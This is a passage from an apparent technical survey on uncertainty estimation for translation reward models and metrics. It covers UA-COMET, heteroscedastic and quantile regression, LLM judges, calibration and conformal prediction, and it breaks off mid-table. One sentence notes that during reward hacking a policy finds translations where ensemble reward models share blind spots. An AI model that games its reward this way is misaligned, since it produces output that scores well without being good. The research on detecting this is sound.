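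Reducing model uncertainty takes training data that is relevant as well as plentiful. Young (2026) proves this in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, and the proof's construction can be adapted to translation. Suppose a reward model learns only from ratings of news, and the open question is whether lawyers accept a modernised wording in contracts. If news ratings carry no information about the lawyers' standard, a million more leave the uncertainty unchanged, but one reliable rating from a lawyer removes it. Young also shows that uncertainty falls slowly when only a small share of the data comes from the missing domain. With one contract in every 10,000 examples, developers need thousands of examples before the uncertainty falls much. Real domains usually have more in common than the two in this example, so news ratings would probably teach the model something about contracts.

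MetricX's high scores for Korean output are also a case of model uncertainty. More ratings of ordinary translations would do little to correct them, but ratings of Korean output could help.

### Model uncertainty and annotator disagreement

A model's uncertainty can still help predict where people will find errors. *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) tested methods for finding the wrong words in a translation instead of scoring it as a whole. The data included machine translations of social media posts and biomedical abstracts from English into Italian and Dutch. Six professional translators per language had corrected the same texts, and each word a translator changed counted as an error for that translator.

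Sarti and colleagues measured the translation model's own uncertainty, which is separate from a reward model's. They ran the translation model ten times with random parts of the network switched off, a technique called Monte Carlo dropout, and recorded how much the log-probability of each word varied. In one sentence, the model had translated "jump through extra hoops" as *fare un salto in più*, literally "make one more jump", and the variance was highest on *salto*. One translator replaced the phrase with an Italian idiom about somersaults, and another changed the jump to a "step".

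The team then counted how many translators had changed each word and correlated the counts with each method's scores. As the number of translators rose from one to six, the correlations increased for all the methods they reported. Dropout variance improved more steeply than the other strong methods, and with more translators it overtook the error marks that XCOMET normally produces. Sarti and colleagues suggest that model uncertainty might therefore help predict disagreement among annotators.

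This evidence is indirect because the number of annotators who changed a word doesn't measure how much they disagreed. When all six change a word, the count is at its highest, but they agree that the word needed changing. They disagree most about whether to change a word when three change it and three leave it. Most translators changed fewer than a quarter of the words, so counts and disagreement often rise together. Still, the correlation mainly shows that the translation model is uncertain about words that people are likely to change. Counts from six people are also less noisy than one person's choices, which raises the correlation for any useful method.

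The choice of annotator changed which method looked better. For Italian, the table compares dropout variance with the standard marks from the larger version of XCOMET. The F1 score combines the proportion of marked words that are errors with the proportion of errors that are marked, and a perfect method scores 1.

| Share of text the translator changed | F1, dropout variance | F1, XCOMET's standard marks |
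|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| 8% | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| 11% | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| 15% | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 18% | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| 22% | 0.40 | 0.32 |

XCOMET did better for the three translators who changed least, and dropout variance did better for the three who changed most. Much of this difference probably reflects how readily each method marks errors. The researchers chose the best cut-off on the dropout scores for each translator, whereas XCOMET's standard marks are fixed and miss many errors. With a similarly adjusted cut-off on its error probabilities, XCOMET beat dropout variance for all six translators. Average rankings were mostly stable, but with one translator's labels the confidence intervals of the best methods largely overlapped, so Sarti and colleagues recommend using several sets of annotations.

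A client could settle some of these differences by stating how heavily to edit, so some of the apparent data uncertainty in these annotations may be specification uncertainty.

### How missing context passes for noise

When raters disagree over whether to use *tu* or *vous*, their scores alone don't show whether they imagined different audiences or had different tastes. Vashurin and colleagues point out that separating specification uncertainty from data uncertainty requires assumptions or extra information about the specification.

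The same variance of 625 can belong to any of the three kinds, depending on the input and the training:

- If the input never includes the audience, the 625 is part of the data uncertainty of the task as posed. Asking the client would remove it, which is the reason to label it specification uncertainty.
- If the input names the audience and the model has learned to use it, the 625 disappears and only the raters' 100 remains.
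- If the input names the audience but the model still outputs 65 because its training data rarely did, the score is 25 points wrong for either reader. The squared error is again 625, but it is now model uncertainty, which training on ratings with stated audiences would reduce.

Even the uncertainty about a coin toss changes category in this way. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) observes that someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the result better than chance, and concludes that the two standard kinds of uncertainty are distinct only within a particular model of the problem.

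### Whether specification uncertainty is a third kind

The case against a third kind of uncertainty is that the existing definitions already cover it. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) defines data uncertainty as the variance of the outcome given the input, and everything else as epistemic. Under that definition, an audience missing from the input contributes to data uncertainty. A survey, *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2025), likewise classes uncertainty from ambiguous or underspecified prompts as aleatoric. Specifications are also only one kind of input that can be missing. If missing specifications deserve their own category, missing references might too, and the list could grow indefinitely.

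Supporters answer that the two-way division hides a useful option, which is to ask the user for more information. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) argue in *Position* that uncertainty from an underspecified request is "neither strictly aleatoric nor epistemic". It looks reducible if the system can ask another question, but irreducible if the system has only the conversation so far. They add that developers can't train it away, because it arises when a user leaves something out. Research on reward models usually doesn't treat it as a separate category. For example, *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that treat the variance of predicted scores as data uncertainty and the spread over possible model weights as model uncertainty.

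Vashurin and colleagues tested whether separating specification uncertainty helps in practice. They removed key information from passages that language models needed to answer questions, and also used a set of naturally ambiguous questions. Another language model wrote five possible clarifications of each input, and the researchers measured specification uncertainty by how much the answers changed from one clarification to another. The table shows how well each measure detected underspecified inputs across three groups of models. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

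| Measure | Passages with missing information | Ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|
| Specification uncertainty | 0.77–0.79 | 0.60–0.67 |
| Data uncertainty remaining after clarification | 0.54–0.58 | 0.51–0.54 |
| Model uncertainty | 0.52–0.53 | 0.44–0.55 |
| Ordinary data uncertainty, without clarifications | 0.74–0.77 | 0.49–0.51 |

In these tests, none of which involved translation, separating specification uncertainty made a clear difference for ambiguous questions, where the ordinary measure was no better than guessing. For incomplete passages, the ordinary measure was nearly as good. For predicting wrong answers to well-specified questions, the ordinary measure was slightly better than the data uncertainty that remained after clarification. If the language model writes five clarifications that are too similar, the estimate of specification uncertainty will be too low, and implausible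 clarifications can make it too high.

For translation, the separate label is worth keeping because it identifies cases where asking the client a question could reduce uncertainty more than collecting another thousand ratings. The amount of this uncertainty depends on what the reward model already receives, so it isn't a fixed property of the text. The mathematics also relies on the client having a definite intention that a question would reveal. But Koby and colleagues observed that clients often don't know their own requirements. In those cases, the question prompts the client to choose a standard, and until they do, the reward model has no correct answer to estimate.

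## Reward models that output a distribution of scores

A distributional reward model outputs a probability for each possible score instead of a single score such as 65. Most such models output the mean and variance of a normal distribution (a bell curve). Some methods estimate model uncertainty by measuring how much the score would change if the model had learned different weights from the same ratings. Others estimate data uncertainty by training the model to predict how much raters' scores vary. None of these methods takes the translation's purpose as input, so uncertainty about an unstated audience usually appears as data uncertainty, if at all.

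### Gaussian processes and Bayesian last layers

A Gaussian process predicts the score of a new translation from the scores of similar ones. Let $x$ stand for a source and its translation together, and let the kernel $k(x,x')$ measure how similar two such inputs are. Given $n$ rated examples with scores $\mathbf{s}$, measured from their average, the prediction is

$$\hat\mu(x)=\mathbf{k}_x^\top(K+\sigma_n^2I)^{-1}\mathbf{s},\qquad \hat\sigma^2(x)=k(x,x)-\mathbf{k}_x^\top(K+\sigma_n^2I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}_x$$

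The matrix $K$ holds the similarities among the rated examples, $\mathbf{k}_x$ holds their similarities to the new translation, and $\sigma_n^2$ is the variance of the rating noise. With a fixed kernel, the scores affect only the mean. The variance depends on how close the new translation is to rated ones, so it measures model uncertainty. Suppose quality has a standard deviation of 20 points before any ratings, and rating noise has a standard deviation of 10. Rating one example whose quality correlates at 0.9 with that of the new translation reduces the standard deviation of the new translation's quality to about 12, while rating an unrelated example leaves it at 20.

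Inverting the matrix takes time proportional to the cube of $n$, so ten times as many ratings take a thousand times as long. Beck, Specia and Cohn applied Gaussian processes to quality estimation in 2016. In 2021, Glushkova and colleagues knew of no other work on uncertainty in quality-estimation scores. They considered Gaussian processes hard to combine with neural metrics and not competitive with them.

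A Bayesian last layer applies the same calculation inside a neural reward model. The network turns each input into a feature vector $\phi(x)$, and the reward is a weighted sum of the features. Developers freeze the network and replace the single set of final weights with a distribution over all the weights that could explain the ratings. If each weight has a variance of $\sigma_w^2$ beforehand, the variance of the reward is

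$$\hat\sigma^2(x)=\phi(x)^\top A^{-1}\phi(x),\qquad A=\frac{I}{\sigma_w^2}+\frac{1}{\sigma_n^2}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\phi(x_k)\phi(x_k)^\top$$

Suppose one feature is 1 for news and 0 for everything else, and another does the same for contracts. With the standard deviations used above, 100 rated news translations reduce the uncertainty about news from 20 points to 1, while a single rated contract reduces the uncertainty about contracts from 20 to 9. For preference data, *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) builds a similar matrix from the difference between the two feature vectors in each pair.

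Each score takes one ordinary pass through the network plus a small matrix calculation. But the variance reflects only uncertainty about the last layer. If the frozen network gives a Korean translation almost the same features as a good Chinese one, both receive nearly the same reward and a similarly small variance.

### UA-COMET: scoring a translation many times

Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles need no kernel or frozen features. They collect $N$ scores $r_1,\dots,r_N$ for the same translation and calculate

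$$\hat\mu=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}r_i,\qquad \hat\sigma^2=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(r_i-\hat\mu)^2$$

Dropout scores a translation $N$ times with one network, switching off different random units each time. A deep ensemble uses $N$ networks trained from different random starting weights, each of which scores the translation once. Both methods are meant to estimate model uncertainty and can entirely miss disagreement between raters. If half the raters give a translation 40 and half give it 90, five networks trained on squared error could all output 65, and the variance across their scores would be zero.

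Glushkova and colleagues added both methods to COMET in 2021 and called the result UA-COMET. They used 100 dropout runs or an ensemble of five networks, and fitted a bell curve to the scores. A 95% interval then runs from $\hat\mu-1.96\hat\sigma$ to $\hat\mu+1.96\hat\sigma$. Because the raw variance depended heavily on settings such as the dropout rate, they replaced it with $\alpha\hat\sigma^2+\beta$ and chose the two constants on held-out human scores. The constant $\beta$ widens every interval, so it can make up for rater noise on average, but it can't show which translations raters disagree about. (Conformal prediction also uses held-out scores to set the width of intervals.)

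The example has two Russian translations of "She said, 'That's not going to work.'" The human scores are standardised, so 0 is average and 1 is one standard deviation above it.

| Literal meaning of the Russian | Human score | COMET | UA-COMET mean | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "that's not willing to work" | −0.815 | 0.586 | 0.149 | −0.92 to 1.22 |
| "That will not work" | 0.768 | 1.047 | 1.023 | 0.673 to 1.374 |

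COMET gave the first translation an above-average score, although the translation turns a prediction into a refusal. UA-COMET's interval is three times as wide for this translation as for the second, and it includes the human score of −0.815, but only near its lower end. The fitted bell curve gives a score that low or lower a probability of only about 4%, so by UA-COMET's estimate the translation was still probably acceptable. The wide interval is a reason to have someone check the translation, but it doesn't provide a usable estimate of its quality.

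Over nine language pairs, the correlation between the predicted standard deviation and the size of the error ranged from 0.02 to 0.28 for dropout and from 0.07 to 0.48 for ensembles. For two pairs, using the same variance for every translation fit the human scores better than either method. Correlations were higher when Glushkova and colleagues tested against professional MQM scores, with dropout reaching 0.41 for English to German and 0.31 for Chinese to English. Part of the weak correlation therefore came from noise in the earlier human scores.

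Extra references improved the scores as well as narrowing the intervals. The English-to-German data had three human references: A; B, an independent translation; and P, a paraphrase of A. With one reference chosen at random, the metric's correlation with MQM was 0.402 and the average variance was 0.825. With all three, the correlation rose to 0.455 and the variance fell to 0.702. However, reference A alone did about as well, with 0.452 and 0.674, so extra references helped mainly by reducing the risk of relying on a poor one. They hardly changed the correlation between uncertainty and error.

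UA-COMET can also rank translations by their risk of being bad. If $c$ is the lowest acceptable score and $\Phi$ is the cumulative probability of a standard bell curve, then

$$P(S\le c)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{c-\hat\mu}{\hat\sigma}\right)$$

Suppose $c$ is 50. A translation with a mean of 75 and a standard deviation of 20 has an 11% chance of falling below it, while one with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 5 has almost no chance. A human editor would receive the translation with the lower mean first if they were ranked by mean, but the other one first if they were ranked by the risk of falling below $c$.

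Glushkova and colleagues tested how well this finds the worst 2% of English-to-German translations, measured by MQM penalty per word. They assumed no human reference was available and used another system's translation instead. Ranking by risk found more of these translations than ranking by COMET's score or UA-COMET's mean once the list for checking had more than a few items. The test covered one language pair, and they had tuned the threshold on similar data.

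### Predicting the spread in one pass

Scoring every translation 100 times is expensive in reinforcement learning, which needs a reward for every sample. Zerva, Glushkova and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Uncertainty in Machine Translation Evaluation*, trained COMET to predict uncertainty as an output instead. In heteroscedastic regression, named after the statistical term for noise that varies from case to case, the network outputs $\hat\mu$ and $\log\hat\sigma^2$, and training minimises

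$$L_{\text{HTS}}=\frac{(s-\hat\mu)^2}{2\hat\sigma^2}+\frac12\log\hat\sigma^2$$

Apart from a constant, this is the negative log-probability of the human score $s$ under the predicted bell curve. If the mean is wrong by 20 points, the loss is 4.3 for a predicted variance of 100, 3.5 for 400 and 3.8 for 1,600. The loss is lowest when the predicted variance equals the squared error, which here is 400. Since most translations have only one score, the network learns the typical squared error for translations that look alike.

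For the same error, a translation with a predicted variance of 400 has a quarter as much influence on the predicted mean during training as one with a variance of 100. This protects the mean from noisy ratings, but the network can also learn too little from difficult translations. The method is meant to model uncertainty in the data, but inconsistent ratings and poor predictions both increase the squared error, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

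When several people have scored the same translation, developers can train on their disagreement directly. Divergence minimisation fits the predicted bell curve to one with the raters' mean $m$ and variance $v$, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$L_{\text{KL}}=\frac{(m-\hat\mu)^2+v}{2\hat\sigma^2}+\frac12\log\frac{\hat\sigma^2}{v}-\frac12$$

For raters who give 60, 80 and 100, the loss is zero when the network predicts a mean of 80 and a variance of 267. Averaging $L_{\text{HTS}}$ over the same three scores gives the same expression apart from a constant, so the two losses rest on the same principle, and this method gains from having several ratings of each translation. Such data is scarce, and a variance estimated from only three raters has a typical error about as large as the variance itself.

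Direct uncertainty prediction trains a second network on the first one's mistakes. The metric scores a set of translations that it didn't train on, and the second network learns to predict the error $e=|s-r|$ for each one by minimising

$$L_{\text{DUP}}=\frac{e^2}{2\hat e^2}+\frac12\log\hat e^2$$

The second network must be trained on separate data because a metric's errors on its own training examples are unusually small. Zerva and colleagues use the method to estimate model uncertainty, but the errors also include rater noise, so the second network estimates the two combined.

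Combining heteroscedastic regression with dropout estimates both model and data uncertainty. Each run produces a mean and a variance. The total uncertainty is the variance of the means (model uncertainty) plus the average of the variances (data uncertainty). If two runs give means of 60 and 70 and variances of 90 and 110, model uncertainty contributes 25 and data uncertainty 100.

The table shows how many passes each method needs per score and how well its predicted uncertainty correlated with the actual error, averaged over language pairs.

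| Method | Passes | Direct assessment | MQM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 100 | 0.106 | 0.179 |
| Deep ensemble | 5 | 0.134 | 0.128 |
| Heteroscedastic regression | 1 | 0.177 | 0.307 |
| Heteroscedastic regression with dropout | 100 | 0.254 | 0.311 |
| Divergence minimisation | 1 | not tested | 0.296 |
| Direct uncertainty prediction | 2 | 0.182 | 0.285 |

These correlations are low, but even a model that predicted the spread perfectly would not come near 1. If errors had a standard deviation of 5 for half the translations and 15 for the rest, a model that always predicted the correct standard deviation would reach a correlation of only 0.51, because some errors in the noisier group are small by chance.

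### Bad references and unfamiliar domains

Zerva and colleagues also tested which methods respond to particular causes of uncertainty. For English-to-German translations with several references, they compared the best reference with the worst, keeping only cases where the two differed by at least 10 MQM points, the equivalent of two major errors. A method succeeded if it was less uncertain with the better reference. Heteroscedastic regression, with or without dropout, and divergence minimisation succeeded far more often than plain dropout, ensembles or direct uncertainty prediction. In one example, the translation was identical to the good reference, but dropout was still more uncertain with that reference than with the bad one.

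The results differed when the domain changed from English-to-Russian news, which resembled the training data, to TED talks, which did not. Direct uncertainty prediction gave higher uncertainty for the talks, as it should. Heteroscedastic regression gave about the same uncertainty for both. Dropout and the ensemble gave lower uncertainty for the talks, even though they are meant to measure model uncertainty.

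A likely reason is that networks trained on the same ratings have the same gaps in knowledge. They can agree closely on a wrong score for an unfamiliar text, and switching off random units in one network doesn't give it knowledge it never had. During reward hacking, a policy finds translations unlike the training data, and a small variance there may only mean that the networks make the same mistake. The test covered one language pair and one change of domain, so direct uncertainty prediction might also fail on text as strange as a Korean answer to a request for Chinese.

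### One network for the score and its error

Direct uncertainty prediction needs a second network. Zouhar, Züfle and colleagues (2025), in *Early-Exit and Instant Confidence Translation Quality Estimation*, removed this cost with Instant Confidence COMET, in which one network outputs the score $r$ and its own expected error $\hat e$. The loss is

$$L=(s-r)^2+\lambda\bigl(|s-r|-\hat e\bigr)^2$$

The second term adjusts only $\hat e$, because otherwise the network could improve its error predictions by making its scores worse in predictable ways. For a bell curve, the standard deviation is about 1.25 times the expected error, so a predicted error of 8 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 10.

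The researchers trained each method on WMT data from 2019 to 2022 and tested it on 116,000 segments from 2023.

| Method | Cost | Score's correlation with human scores | Predicted error's correlation with actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant Confidence ($\lambda=0.7$) | 1× | 0.326 | 0.228 |
| Separate error network | 2× | 0.327 | 0.216 |
| Dropout, average of 100 runs as the score | 100× | 0.281 | 0.333 |
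| Dropout for uncertainty, ordinary score | 100× | 0.327 | 0.134 |

Dropout predicted errors best, but only the errors of its own averaged score, which was less accurate than the ordinary score. It predicted the ordinary score's errors poorly, so developers can't pair that score with dropout's uncertainty estimate. Instant Confidence was almost as accurate as plain COMET and needed about as much computation. Zouhar and colleagues call its uncertainty estimate epistemic, but it estimates the distance from a human score and therefore includes that score's noise.

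An earlier attempt to predict a metric's reliability had failed. *Poor Man's Quality Estimation* (2023) describes a model that estimates a translation's BLEU score without seeing the reference translation. A simple classifier used the model's final layer to predict whether each estimate was within 10% of the true score. It was right 63.4% of the time, compared with 51.6% for always giving the more common answer. BLEU scores don't come from human raters, so inconsistent ratings can't explain the failure, though the missing reference might.

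### Mean-and-variance and quantile models for assistants

The same methods work for other generated text. The model in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (2024) scores an assistant's answers for qualities such as helpfulness, coherence and verbosity. Like heteroscedastic COMET, it outputs a mean and a log standard deviation, here for each quality, and treats the variance as data uncertainty. It adds the variances to get a total, which equals the variance of the summed scores only if the scores are uncorrelated. An ensemble of these models estimates model uncertainty.

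A bell curve fits ratings with two peaks badly, such as those for the *tu* version of "I am glad that you agree". Quantile regression makes no assumption about the shape. The quantile at level $\tau$ is the score that a share $\tau$ of ratings falls below, so the quantile at 0.5 is the median. For each level, the model outputs a value $q_\tau$ and minimises

$$L_\tau=\begin{cases}\tau\,(s-q_\tau) & \text{if } s\ge q_\tau\\(1-\tau)\,(q_\tau-s) & \text{if } s<q_\tau\end{cases}$$

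For $\tau=0.9$, the loss is nine times as large when the output is too low as when it is too high by the same amount. Training therefore raises $q_{0.9}$ until only a tenth of the ratings are above it.

In the *tu* example, ratings centre on 90 for a friend and 40 for a business partner, with a standard deviation of 10 in each group. The quantiles at 0.25 and 0.75 are then 40 and 90. Between 0.45 and 0.55, the quantile jumps from 53 to 77 because few ratings lie between those scores.

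In *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, Dorka (2024) applied quantile regression to a reward model for assistants. A frozen 8-billion-parameter language model turns each answer into features. For each of 19 attributes, 19 linear layers predict the quantiles from 0.05 to 0.95. Another network sets each attribute's weight based on the user's request. Dorka trained this network with the Bradley–Terry loss on the mean of the combined distribution. The extra layers add very little computation.

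On RewardBench, which tests whether reward models rate the better of two answers higher, the quantile model scored 91.2 and a similar model that outputs one number per attribute scored 90.8. Dorka suspects that quantiles handle conflicting ratings better, but the difference is small and the experiment didn't isolate the cause.

The model combines attributes by averaging their quantiles, which also limits what it can represent. If one attribute's scores cluster at 0.2 and another's at 0.9, equal weights produce a single cluster at 0.55, whereas a mixture of the two distributions would keep both clusters. The final distribution can therefore show two peaks when raters disagree about one attribute, but it doesn't show a conflict between attributes, such as an answer that is very helpful but unsafe.

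### Why a preference probability doesn't measure ignorance

A Bradley–Terry model already outputs a probability, but it is the probability that a rater prefers one text to another. A value of 0.5 could mean that a thousand raters split evenly over similar pairs, or that the training data contained no similar pairs. *RewardUQ* (2026) distinguishes data uncertainty, which is the randomness of raters' choices, from model uncertainty, which is ignorance about the underlying reward.

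An ensemble of reward models can be used to distinguish data uncertainty from disagreement between the models. Suppose ten models all output a probability of 0.5 for one pair of translations, while for another pair five output 0.95 and five output 0.05. The average is 0.5 for both pairs, so the total variance of the choice is 0.25 for both. For the first pair, all of this variance is data uncertainty. For the second, about 0.05 is data uncertainty and 0.20 is disagreement between the models.

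Scores from an ensemble of preference models need careful interpretation, because only the differences between rewards are meaningful. For this reason, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) concludes that a single Bradley–Terry score has no probabilistic meaning of its own. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) reports an experiment with ten reward models trained under identical conditions. On a scale from 1 to 20, their rewards for the preferred answer had a median variance of 3.81 for chat and 5.14 for safety questions. The variance of the difference between the rewards for the preferred and rejected answers was smaller, with a mean of 2.37 for chat and 0.09 for reasoning. Much of the apparent disagreement probably came from arbitrary offsets between the models' scores.

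The Bradley–Terry model also can't represent one translation as more controversial than another. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that Bradley–Terry is a special case of a model in which every text has a random score and raters choose the text that scores higher. One standard derivation adds independent noise from the same Gumbel distribution to each score, so the spread is the same for every text, whether or not raters agree about it.

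Hidden context can even reverse the ranking. Suppose 60% of raters imagine a friend and score *tu* at 90 and *vous* at 85, while the rest imagine a business partner and score *tu* at 40 and *vous* at 90. The average is 70 for *tu* and 87 for *vous*. But if each rater chooses the version they scored higher, *tu* wins 60% of the comparisons, so the Bradley–Terry model gives it a lead of 0.41. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) cites a general proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues that when raters' choices depend on unobserved context and the pairs are drawn uniformly, the best-fitting model ranks texts by how often they win comparisons, not by their average value.

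### Score distributions from language model judges

A language model judge produces a distribution without extra training, because it assigns a probability to each possible score before writing one. Suppose a judge gives one translation a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, and gives another a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 1. The most likely score is 4 for both, but the means are 4.4 and 2.8. *TrustJudge* (2025) identifies the information lost by keeping only the most likely score as a main source of inconsistency between judges' scores and their direct comparisons, and recommends using the mean.

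Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that when judging assistants' answers, the mean of the distribution was more accurate than the most likely score in 92 of 120 cases, largely because it produced fewer ties. Asking the judge to reason in writing first made the distribution much narrower. For GPT-4o scoring single answers on RewardBench, the average standard deviation fell from 0.103 to 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1, while accuracy using the mean fell slightly, from 88.0% to 87.4%. Once the judge has written an argument for one score, the remaining spread mostly reflects that argument. Repeating the whole process several times might recover the rest of the judge's uncertainty, but the researchers didn't test this.

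Judges can also give a range of scores. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), prompted language models give an interval from $a$ to $b$, and the variance is $(b-a)^2/12$, which assumes every score in the interval is equally likely. A range of 60 to 90 therefore has a standard deviation of 8.7. The experiment defines the midpoint as the true reward, so it can't show whether the ranges match human ratings. *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) addresses that problem by training judges to match the distribution of human ratings, much as divergence minimisation does for metrics.

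Pooling several judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) combined the score distributions of six small language models acting as judges, using a network to set each judge's weight on each example. Over ten test settings, the average rank correlation with human scores was 0.383, compared with 0.304 when every judge had equal weight. But the judges' errors correlated at 0.78 on average. If the errors are equally large, averaging six such judges reduces the error variance by only 19%, compared with 83% for independent judges. Some of the shared error may be noise in the human scores, since all the judges were compared with the same scores.

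The pool did poorly on translation. On WMT's MQM data, with scores from 1 to 10, a pool of three judges reached a correlation of 0.247, while COMET alone reached 0.433. Adding COMET to the pool lowered the correlation to 0.162 because the network combined COMET's output badly with the judges' outputs. Liu and colleagues also did not show that the judges' score probabilities are calibrated, so their spread may not match the spread of human ratings.

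### A translation model's confidence in its own output

A translation model's own probabilities can also indicate quality. *UvA-MT at WMT25 Evaluation Task* (Wu and Monz, 2025) scores translations by the average log-probability that the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 gives their words. This measures how likely the model would be to write the translation. A good but unusual wording can have a low probability because the model spreads probability over many other good wordings.

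Wu and Monz therefore trained the model to make its probabilities follow quality more closely. GPT-4o-mini wrote 16 translations of each source, and a large version of CometKiwi scored them. With $z_i$ for the log-probability of translation $i$ and $q_i$ for its CometKiwi score, training minimised

$$L=-\frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\frac{z_i-\mu_z}{\sigma_z}\cdot\frac{q_i-\mu_q}{\sigma_q}+L_{\text{sft}}$$

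The first term is the negative correlation between log-probability and score for one source. The second is ordinary supervised training on the highest-scoring translations, which stops the probabilities from drifting. In earlier tests on English to German, a 13-billion-parameter model trained this way agreed with human scores better than a standard version of CometKiwi. The model learned from a metric that used human scores, not from the scores directly, so it could inherit that metric's errors.

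In preliminary tests on the competition's data, the model gave much higher scores to its own translations. This happens because translation models usually search for a translation with a high probability, so a score based on probability favours whatever the search finds. Wu and Monz expect most metrics based on a translation model's uncertainty to have this problem. Training the same model with such a score would reinforce the wordings to which it already assigns a high probability, including mistakes.

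## Checking whether stated confidence can be trusted

A reward model might give a translation a score of 78 with a 90% interval from 66 to 90. Whether such intervals are right can only be checked over many translations. Across a thousand, about 900 of the human scores should fall inside their intervals. If only 240 do, the model is badly overconfident, and any training method that relies on the intervals will give too much weight to unreliable scores.

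### Coverage, calibration error, sharpness and likelihood

Coverage is the share of human scores that fall inside a model's intervals at one confidence level. Calibration error compares coverage with the stated confidence at several levels. If $\text{cov}(\gamma)$ is the coverage of the intervals at level $\gamma$, the average error over $M$ levels is

$$\text{ECE}=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\bigl|\text{cov}(\gamma_m)-\gamma_m\bigr|$$

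For example, if a model's 50%, 80% and 90% intervals contain 40%, 75% and 88% of the human scores, its calibration error is 5.7 percentage points.

Sharpness is the average width of the intervals, and narrower intervals are better if coverage is right. Negative log-likelihood measures calibration and sharpness together, and lower values are better. For predicted bell curves, it is the loss that heteroscedastic regression minimises, averaged over all translations, plus a constant of $\frac12\log(2\pi)$.

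Coverage alone is easy to achieve. As *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) points out, the largest possible prediction set always contains the right answer. For translation scores, that set is the interval from 0 to 100. A model could also give every translation a score of 70 and a 90% interval from 40 to 95. If 90% of human scores lie in that range, the model has exactly the right coverage but can't tell a good translation from a bad one.

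Intervals of equal width can be uninformative even when the scores are useful. Suppose a reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 5 points on easy translations and 15 on hard ones, and half the translations are easy. The table compares fixed-width intervals with intervals whose width varies with difficulty.

| | Fixed width | Matched to difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Interval for easy translations | ±19.2 | ±8.2 |
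| Interval for hard translations | ±19.2 | ±24.7 |
| Coverage, easy translations | nearly 100% | 90% |
| Coverage, hard translations | 80% | 90% |
| Coverage overall | 90% | 90% |
| Average width | 38.4 | 32.9 |

Both sets of intervals have 90% coverage overall, but the fixed ones don't help an editor choose which translations to check. They don't help in training either, because they would lower every reward equally. Unlike overall coverage, the negative log-likelihood differs, at 3.58 for bell curves matched to the difficulty and 3.83 for a single curve with the overall variance.

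A more direct test is whether a model makes smaller errors where it is more confident. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured their model's errors on the half of the test answers with the lowest predicted uncertainty. On HelpSteer, a collection of rated answers from AI assistants, the mean squared error on that half was 0.387, compared with 0.611 on a random half for a model without uncertainty estimates. Some of the gain may come from more accurate scores overall, since this measure reflects both the accuracy of the scores and the quality of the uncertainty estimates.

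### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction gives any reward model intervals with the right average coverage, using a set of held-out human scores. With 99 held-out translations and a 90% target, it works as follows:

1. Set aside 99 translations with human scores that the reward model didn't train on.
2. Score each one with the reward model and record the size of its error, $e_i=|s_i-r_i|$.
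3. Sort the errors and take the one in position $\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, where $n$ is the number of held-out translations and $1-\alpha$ is the target. Here that is $100\times0.9$, so take the 90th smallest error. Suppose it is 12 points.
4. Add and subtract 12 from the score of each new translation. A predicted 78 becomes an interval from 66 to 90.

The method assumes exchangeability, meaning that swapping the new translation with any of the held-out ones would not change the probabilities. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking of all the errors, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This holds whatever the distribution of the errors or the quality of the reward model, though a poor model will have wide intervals. In general, if no errors are tied, coverage is between $1-\alpha$ and $1-\alpha+1/(n+1)$.

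This guarantee holds on average over the held-out sets that developers might have drawn. The coverage from a particular set has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points with 99 translations and about 1 with 999. Zerva and Martins (2023), in *Conformalizing Machine Translation Evaluation*, consider about 1,000 a reasonable size for most purposes.

The basic method gives every translation an interval of the same width. To make the width vary, developers divide each held-out error by the model's predicted uncertainty $u_i$ before sorting. If $\hat q$ is the ratio in the chosen position, the interval for a new translation is

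$$\bigl[r(x)-\hat q\,u(x),\;\; r(x)+\hat q\,u(x)\bigr]$$

If $\hat q$ is 2, a translation with a score of 78 and a predicted uncertainty of 4 gets an interval from 70 to 86. With an uncertainty of 10, the interval runs from 58 to 98. The average guarantee is the same as before. But $\hat q$ stretches every interval by the same factor, so it can't correct a model that predicts the least uncertainty where its errors are largest.

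### Coverage of translation metrics

Zerva and Martins applied this method to COMET. They trained the metric on direct assessments from WMT's 2017 to 2019 competitions and tested it on 16 language pairs from 2020. They set a 90% coverage target and used ten random choices of held-out data. The table shows coverage for five ways of predicting uncertainty. The "rescaled" column uses the older correction from Glushkova and colleagues, which adjusts the variance to minimise calibration error over many confidence levels. The widths are for the conformal intervals and are in standard deviations of the human scores.

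| Method | Original | Rescaled | Conformal | $\hat q$ | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 23.8% | 66.6% | 90.0% | 8.01 | 2.63 |
| Deep ensemble | 29.1% | 66.2% | 91.3% | 7.06 | 3.07 |
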